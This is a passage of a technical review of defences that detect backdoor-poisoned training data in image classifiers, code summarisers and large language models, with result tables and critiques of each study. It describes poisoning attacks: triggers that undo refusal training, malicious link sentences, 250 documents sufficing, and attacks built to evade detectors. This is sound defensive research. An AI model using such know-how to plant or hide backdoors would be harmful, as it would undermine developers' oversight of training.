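The averages don't show how often a method either works or fails completely. On CIFAR-10, FLARE found at least 88% of the poison in five tests and at most 7% in the other seven. Confusion training found none in six of the 30 tests. Four of SPECTRE's 19 apparent successes were no better than random removal, because poison made up most of the target class.

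Two of the average false positive rates also look wrong. SPECTRE's 3.1% average on CIFAR-10 is raised by one test with a rate of 32.9%. That rate would mean it flagged about 15,600 clean images, but the class it was searching contained only 2,500. The intended figure was probably 3.29%, which would lower the average to 0.6%. Beatrix's 10.6% average on Tiny ImageNet is raised by one rate of 51.5%, roughly ten times its rate in the other eight tests.

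SCR's low false positive rates also understate how much clean data the target class loses, because SCR removes images only from classes it flags as suspicious. If it flagged only the target class, removing 2.0% of all clean images in CIFAR-10 meant removing nearly a fifth of the clean images in that class. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the loss was over 40%. After retraining, accuracy on the target class was two to four percentage points lower than when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned images.

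Their comparison leaves out spectral signatures and activation clustering, but the study by Lin and colleagues includes both. These are averages over its ten attacks on the balanced version of CIFAR-10:

| Method | Poison found | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RPP | 94.9% | 9.1% |
| TED | 90.9% | 9.9% |
| Confusion training | 83.3% | 10.0% |
| ASSET | 81.5% | 14.4% |
| Activation clustering | 65.6% | 11.3% |
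| Spectral signatures | 65.4% | 8.3% |

TED tracks how a sample's position relative to other samples changes from layer to layer. ASSET trains a network to have a low loss on clean samples and a high loss on poisoned ones. Both detected many more poisoned samples than the two methods from 2018, but every method in this table flagged more than 8% of the clean images.

Neither comparison is independent, since each comes from researchers proposing a new method, which ranked first. Both include only attacks that worked well. Yang and colleagues left out three clean-label attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet because their success rates were too low.

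Results for the same method can differ widely between studies. Confusion training found 0% of the poison in tests by Yang and colleagues, 87% in tests by Lin and colleagues, and 93% in tests by Gao and colleagues. All three used CIFAR-10 and the same attack, which aims to make poisoned and clean samples hard to separate, but the amount of poison and the training differed. A single published figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will do on another dataset.

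The datasets are also small and tidy. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, reports that performance on toy benchmarks does not carry over to realistic ones.

### Evidence from the course of training

Telltale, the 2025 detector by Gao and colleagues, does not use representations. It uses each sample's loss over the course of training, on the theory that the network learns the ordinary task and the backdoor in different ways. It works as follows:

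1. Train a network in the ordinary way and record every sample's loss after each epoch.
2. Discard the epochs before the loss on validation data levels off.
3. Compress the rest of each sample's loss history into a short vector with an LSTM, a type of network for sequences.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the vector as a sum of waves, and keep the amplitude and phase of each wave.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and does not need a set number of clusters.

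The last step matters for clean datasets, which should form a single cluster. When Gao and colleagues used 2-means instead, the method flagged 51% of the images in a clean dataset.

Telltale needs no clean samples, but the two methods compared with it do. Each cell in the next table gives the true and false positive rates on CIFAR-10.

| Test | ASSET | Confusion training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
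| Clean-label attack, 25 poisoned images | 90.7% / 1.5% | 12.0% / 8.3% | 95.5% / 0.6% |
| Source-specific trigger | 73.4% / 37.5% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 97.6% / 0.5% |
| Poison designed to reduce separation | 65.3% / 24.6% | 93.5% / 4.9% | 95.3% / 2.0% |
| No poison | – / 37.0% | – / 6.6% | – / 1.2% |

The result with 25 poisoned images is the most striking, because so few samples would barely affect a class's covariance matrix. Telltale also does not need classes. In a test on estimating age from photographs, with 1% of the images poisoned, it found all the poisoned images and flagged 0.04% of the clean ones. On traffic signs, where the largest class had nine times as many images as the smallest, it found 99.2% of the poisoned images from a source-specific attack.

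The method depends heavily on its processing steps. Without the Fourier transform, it flagged 40% of clean images, and without the LSTM, 35%. It is unclear why the Fourier transform helps so much, because on its own it only multiplies all distances between samples by the same factor. The benefit may come from using amplitude and phase, or from rescaling the distances to suit the clustering algorithm's fixed radius. If rescaling is the reason, the same settings might fail on another dataset.

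Gao and colleagues did not run spectral signatures, SPECTRE or Beatrix. They relied on earlier papers in which ASSET and confusion training outperformed these three methods. Neither of the 2026 comparisons includes Telltale, so its advantage over SCR and other recent representation-based methods is untested.

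## Applying the methods to code, text and federated training

Most of the tests so far used image classifiers, where each sample has one label and the network computes one vector for it. A language model that writes answers produces a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own representation at every layer. The answers also have no single label, since two correct answers to the same question may share no words. The attacker may also want something other than a wrong label, such as a link at the end of a correct answer, a reassuring description of unsafe code, or a switch from English to German.

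### Replacing the class and the vector

Sorting samples by class concentrates the poison. In a ten-class dataset, poison that makes up 1% of all samples makes up about 9% of its target class. Without classes, the share stays at 1%, and Tran and colleagues' condition requires the clean and poisoned means to be about 24 standard deviations apart instead of 8. The clean samples also vary more because they cover every topic in the dataset.

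A defender can also group samples by task or prompt template if the dataset records them, but this concentrates the poison only if the attacker favoured some tasks over others. Clustering needs no such records, but the clusters may follow topic or length instead of separating poisoned samples from clean ones.

There are also several ways to get one vector per sample. In a model that reads from left to right, the last token's representation is the only one that depends on the whole text. Averaging the representations of all the tokens uses more of the text but dilutes a short trigger. If the trigger affects 5 of 500 tokens, they contribute 1% of the average. A third option is to combine representations from several layers.

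### Spectral signatures for code

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues tested the 2018 method on models that summarise Python functions in a sentence. Every poisoned function had the same summary, "This function is load from the disk safely." They used three kinds of trigger, none of which changes what the function does. A fixed trigger is the same piece of unused code or the same new name each time, a grammatical trigger is unused code that varies at random, and an adaptive trigger depends on the function around it. On CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on code, all three kinds worked 100% of the time at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

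Earlier work on code scored samples along the top $k = 10$ singular vectors and removed 1.5 times as many samples as were expected to be poisoned. Le and colleagues compared this with 28 settings, which combined seven values of $k$ from 1 to 50, representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removal of 10% or 15% of the data. They retrained after each removal, using 1,260 hours of Nvidia A100 time in total. The table shows the attack success rate after retraining.

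| Trigger | Poison rate | Usual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The paper reports that the usual setting was not the best for six attacks, with an average improvement of 41.7 percentage points from using the best one. The table shows only five such attacks, with an average improvement of 50 points. Both averages depend on choosing the best setting after seeing the results, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not do.

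The number of singular vectors, $k$, mattered most when there was little poison. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack success rate averaged 11% with $k$ of 10 or more and 98% with $k$ of 3 or less. This is consistent with ordinary variation in the code taking up the first few directions. At 5% and 10%, small values of $k$ did slightly better, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

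The attacks with the least poison were the easiest to stop, probably partly because of the removal budget. When the poison rate is 1%, removing 10% or 15% of the data means removing at least ten samples for every poisoned one, so the method can catch all the poison even if it ranks some clean samples above poisoned ones. When the rate is 10%, removing 10% of the data catches all the poison only if the ranking is perfect.

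Le and colleagues also ran the method on a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, at a 1% poisoning rate. Raising $k$ from 10 to 50 reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive one, but left it at 100% for the fixed one. All these success rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that the test used very few triggered samples.

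### Choosing the settings without retraining

Retraining the model for every setting takes a lot of compute, so researchers often choose settings by recall, the share of the poison that the method removes. Le and colleagues found that recall predicted the defence's success poorly and proposed the negative predictive value (NPV) instead, the share of the remaining data that is clean. Across all their tests, NPV had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the defence's success, compared with 0.31 for recall.

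Some of this advantage comes from comparing attacks of different sizes. If $p$ is the poison rate, $R$ the recall and $r$ the share of the data removed, then

$$\text{NPV} = 1 - \frac{p\,(1-R)}{1-r}.$$

For any one attack and removal budget, NPV and recall rise and fall together, so they rank the settings in the same order. The results at 1% poison fit this, with correlations of 0.87 for NPV and 0.86 for recall. But at 5% and 10%, the correlation was 0.57 for NPV and close to zero for recall. Mixing two removal budgets can change the order somewhat, but the gap is surprisingly large, and the study does not explain it.

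NPV saves the defender from retraining, but they can still compute it only for poison they planted themselves.

Le and colleagues suggest a separate rule of thumb for choosing $k$ that does not need known poison. It sets a small $k$ if a model scores far above published results, and a large $k$ otherwise. A model trained on many copies of one malicious summary will do unusually well on held-out samples from the same source, because some of the answers are always the same. With clean data, CodeBERT scored 17.7 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. With 10% poison in both the training and test data, it scored about 26. At 1% poison the scores were between 17.4 and 19.5, too close to the clean score to reveal an attack, so a normal score does not show that the data are clean. The rule would also miss poison whose malicious outputs vary.

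Which samples the method misses depends on the model. With an adaptive trigger, the poisoned functions it missed were longer than the ones it caught when it used CodeBERT, but mostly shorter when it used CodeT5. Using both models might therefore catch more poison than either alone, though the study did not test this.

### Hidden states in language models

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines several layers of a language model to detect triggered inputs. The method is for a user who has received a finished model that may have a backdoor, along with a few clean samples, and wants to screen new inputs. A defender could apply the same scores to a training set, although *DUP* does not clean one.

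The method first picks the three layers at which clean samples of different classes are furthest apart. At each layer $i$, it measures the distance of an input's vector $f_i(x)$ from the clean mean, relative to the clean covariance, much as SPECTRE does after whitening. It then looks at how the vector changes from one layer to the next. It puts the differences $f_{i+1}(x) - f_i(x)$ in a table, finds the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, and computes

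$$\frac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

A high value means the vector moves in nearly the same direction at every layer. Hu and colleagues call this a spectral signature, but it compares layers for one input, whereas the 2018 method compares many samples at one layer.

The experiments covered four models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, on two datasets of reviews and one of news stories. The attacks used a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure or a biblical style as the trigger, at a poisoning rate of 20%. On average, the method missed 6.3% of triggered inputs and rejected 5.9% of clean ones. The best of the three older methods, which counts neurons with unusual activations, missed 32.5% of triggered inputs and rejected 5.2% of clean ones.

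The choice of layers mattered more than the second score, which is the layer-to-layer one. On BART, an encoder-decoder model, the AUROC for the rare-word trigger was 0.75 with all the layers and 0.99 with the chosen three. Adding the second score raised the AUROC by 0.14 in that test, but changed it by about 0.01 or less in the other 11.

All of these tasks were classification tasks, and the method used the classes to choose its layers. A defender whose data consists of questions and free-form answers would have to choose layers another way.

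### Gradients instead of hidden states

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, studied models that answer questions in free text. They found that CUBE, an earlier method that clusters the last hidden states, flagged all the poisoned samples but also many clean ones. In a plot, the clean samples formed more than one group, so clustering could not identify which groups were poisoned.

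Their own method, GraCeFul, uses gradients. For one sample, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output layer's weights is

$$G = \sum_t (p_t - e_t)\,h_t^\top ,$$

where $h_t$ is the final hidden vector at position $t$, $p_t$ the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, and $e_t$ a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. This combines all the positions into one matrix per sample. It gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well, so a strange ending to an answer counts for more than it would in a plain average.

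Unlike the gradient methods that Tran and colleagues tried, GraCeFul computes the gradients before fine-tuning, when the model has not yet learned the backdoor. It then applies a cosine transform, which describes each sample's gradient matrix as a sum of waves, and keeps the slowest-varying 1/64 of the result. It reduces each result to 32 numbers, splits the dataset into two clusters and discards the smaller one.

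Like 2-means, this always splits the data, even when there is no poison. GradSentry, which Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *GradSentry*, scores each sample on its own instead. It takes part of the gradient matrix, finds its 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$, and measures how evenly they are spread:

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}.$$

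The score is 0 if only one singular value is above zero, 0.25 if two are equal and the rest are zero, and 1 if all 16 are equal. GradSentry flags samples with high scores. It sets the cut-off at the lowest point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama-2-7B, using four question-answering datasets and four triggers. Each dataset had 3,401 to 5,000 samples, 10% of them poisoned. The figures for clean samples flagged in poisoned data are calculated from the reported recall and F1 scores.

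| | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison found, WebQA dataset | 100% | 89–90% | 100% |
| Poison found, other three datasets | 98–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Clean flagged, WebQA | 20–23% | 0% | 8–10% |
| Clean flagged, other three | 9–48% | 0% | 0–0.6% |
| Clean flagged with no poison present, WebQA | 21% | 48% | 11% |
| Clean flagged with no poison present, other three | 9–43% | 4–22% | 0.1–0.6% |

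GraCeFul was the most precise method on poisoned datasets, but it removed nearly half of one clean dataset. After filtering with any of the three methods, the attack success rate was at most 0.3%. These rates are lower bounds, because an attack counted as successful only if the model's response matched the expected malicious response exactly.

GradSentry also found every poisoned sample at all poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, whereas the F1 scores of the two clustering methods fell to 50% or less once most of the data were poisoned. An attack designed to lower the scores of poisoned samples did not reduce GradSentry's detection rate.

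Zhao, Xu and colleagues argue that poisoned samples score highly because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor from them. Answer length may be a simpler explanation. The gradient is a sum with one term per token, so if the loss covers only the answer, an answer of $T$ tokens gives at most $T$ nonzero singular values. An answer of six tokens then cannot score above 0.65, whatever it contains. Answers in these datasets are usually short, and every poisoned answer, including those in the attack designed to evade the method, ended with the same extra sentence about clicking a link. Ruling out this explanation would require testing datasets with long clean answers, or poison that does not lengthen the answers.

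The layer matters here too, as the automatic cut-off flagged nearly every sample, clean or poisoned, when applied to gradients from the middle of the network. The best cut-off ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80 across six other models with roughly 6 to 9 billion parameters, so a fixed cut-off could miss poisoned samples on one model and flag many clean samples on another.

### Poison that reads like ordinary data

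Even a person can easily notice an appended link. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a harder test, with 100 poisoned samples among 5,040 ordinary ones in a set of mathematics problems. The poisoned samples were relevant questions with sensible answers. Three detectors that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each sample all did poorly. Most configurations found no poison, and the best F1 score was 0.378, from a detector that looked only at the answers.

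These detectors use the text or a general-purpose encoding of it. They do not use the hidden states or gradients of the model that the defender plans to train, so the result does not rule out detecting the poison from those. However, GraCeFul and GradSentry have not been tested this way, and their results so far come from much more conspicuous poison.

### How close the tests come to real training data

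| Study | Data | Largest model tested | What it screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Reviews and news stories with class labels | 3 billion parameters | New inputs |
| Le and colleagues | Python functions with written summaries | 1.5 billion | Training data |
| Wu and colleagues | 3,401 to 5,000 questions and answers | 7 billion | Training data |
| Zhao, Xu and colleagues | The same four datasets | 9 billion | Training data |

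The results from Hu and colleagues are for classification, as are those from the earlier test of Beatrix on toxic comments. The other three studies used the kind of data people use to fine-tune models, but in small amounts, and the researchers added all the known poison themselves. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones in 2026. None of these studies filtered a pretraining corpus, the much larger body of text from which a language model first learns.

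### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Dataset size matters because an attacker does not need more poisoned documents to backdoor a model trained on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models, varying the model size, the number of poisoned documents and, for the two smaller sizes, the amount of clean text. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. With that number, the trigger raised perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) by more than 200, and a rise of 50 was already enough to show that the output had degraded.

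They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

This is a serious problem for any method whose signal depends on the poison share. When the clean data grow a hundredfold, as in the fine-tuning tests, the gap between the clean and poisoned means must be about ten times as large to add the same variance. At the poison share in the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, if the poisoned documents were of typical length, the gap would have to be nearly 800 times the standard deviation of the widest clean direction before plain SVD would pick the direction between the means.

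Whitening reduces the required gap but does not solve the problem. The proof for the simplified version of SPECTRE needs a sample size that grows with $1/\varepsilon^3$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction. If the number of poisoned samples is fixed, doubling the dataset halves $\varepsilon$ and makes the required sample size about eight times as large, so extra data make the requirement harder to meet.

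SCAn also loses sensitivity as the poison share falls. With 250 poisoned samples and a gap of 6 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, splitting the clean samples through the middle fits the data better than the correct split once the group has more than about 14,000 samples.

A defender can respond by dividing the corpus into smaller clusters. If all 250 poisoned documents fell in one cluster of 5,000, the poison share there would be 5%, which SPECTRE can often handle. But the clustering has to keep the poisoned documents together, which is less likely if the attacker spreads them over many topics. Methods that score each sample separately, such as GradSentry or the first stage of Beatrix, produce scores that do not depend on how much other poison there is, but they flag more clean samples as the corpus grows, so the poisoned share of the flagged samples still falls.

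Souly and colleagues did not test any filters or check whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In one experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. Getting 250 documents into a corpus may also be harder than it sounds. Graf and colleagues later estimated a 0.13% success rate for comments on web pages, and at that rate an outsider would need about 190,000 attempts. Someone who supplies fine-tuning data directly would not face that obstacle.

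### Federated training

In federated training, the server never sees the samples, so each client has to score its own small part of the data. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies honest clients who unknowingly collect poisoned samples from their users. It divides WebQA among ten clients, giving each about 340 samples, 34 of them poisoned. GraCeFul found only 47% to 49% of the poisoned samples when each client ran it alone on Llama, and the backdoor still worked at least 86% of the time. On the undivided dataset, GraCeFul had found 87% to 89%.

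ProtegoFed also uses gradients, but its clients share a summary of their samples. Each client clusters its samples and sends the server the centre of the largest cluster. The server then clusters these centres, which can reveal that a client's largest cluster is the poisoned one. Across four datasets, the method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned samples and reduced the attack success rate to almost zero. It requires the server and all clients to be honest, since a dishonest client could send a false centre.

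Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *SCRUB-FL*, assume instead that up to 40% of clients poison their own data, but that these clients still follow the training procedure. In each round:

1. Each client trains the shared model on its own data and collects the representations of each class.
2. It flags samples whose projection onto the top singular vector is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. It also splits each class in two with 2-means and flags the smaller cluster.
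3. It trains a small generator, a network that produces new images, on all the flagged samples.
4. It sends the updated model and the generator to the server, which averages each of them over the clients.

After the last round, the server uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 suspicious images. It trains the shared model to give every class equal probability on these images, while keeping its answers correct on 500 clean images. The method does not remove any samples from the training data.

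Wehbi and colleagues tested this with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset. Malicious clients poisoned 30% of their data with small patches. The figures are averages over three kinds of attack and three proportions of malicious clients.

| | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, accuracy | GTSRB, attack success | GTSRB, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.4% | 81.7% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
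| Fine-Pruning | 8.7% | 72.7% | 9.8% | 42.4% |
| SCRUB-FL | 4.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 91.2% |

SCRUB-FL did better on both measures than Fine-Pruning, an older defence that removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. However, SCRUB-FL's 500 clean images came from the test set, which may have raised its accuracy slightly.

The study reports no detection rates, so these results do not show that the clients found the poison. There are also reasons to doubt that they found it reliably. A CIFAR-10 client has about 500 images, or 50 per class on average, which is very few for estimating directions among hundreds of coordinates. The 2-means step flags part of every class, even on honest clients, so much of the generators' training data was probably clean. The spectral score also uses the projection instead of its square. Because the projection's sign is arbitrary, the poisoned samples may well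 be on the side that the clients never flag.

Leaving out either of the two scores raised the attack success rate in most tests, but the rate stayed below 10% in all of them. The study did not include a version in which clients trained their generators on randomly chosen images, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on detecting poison.
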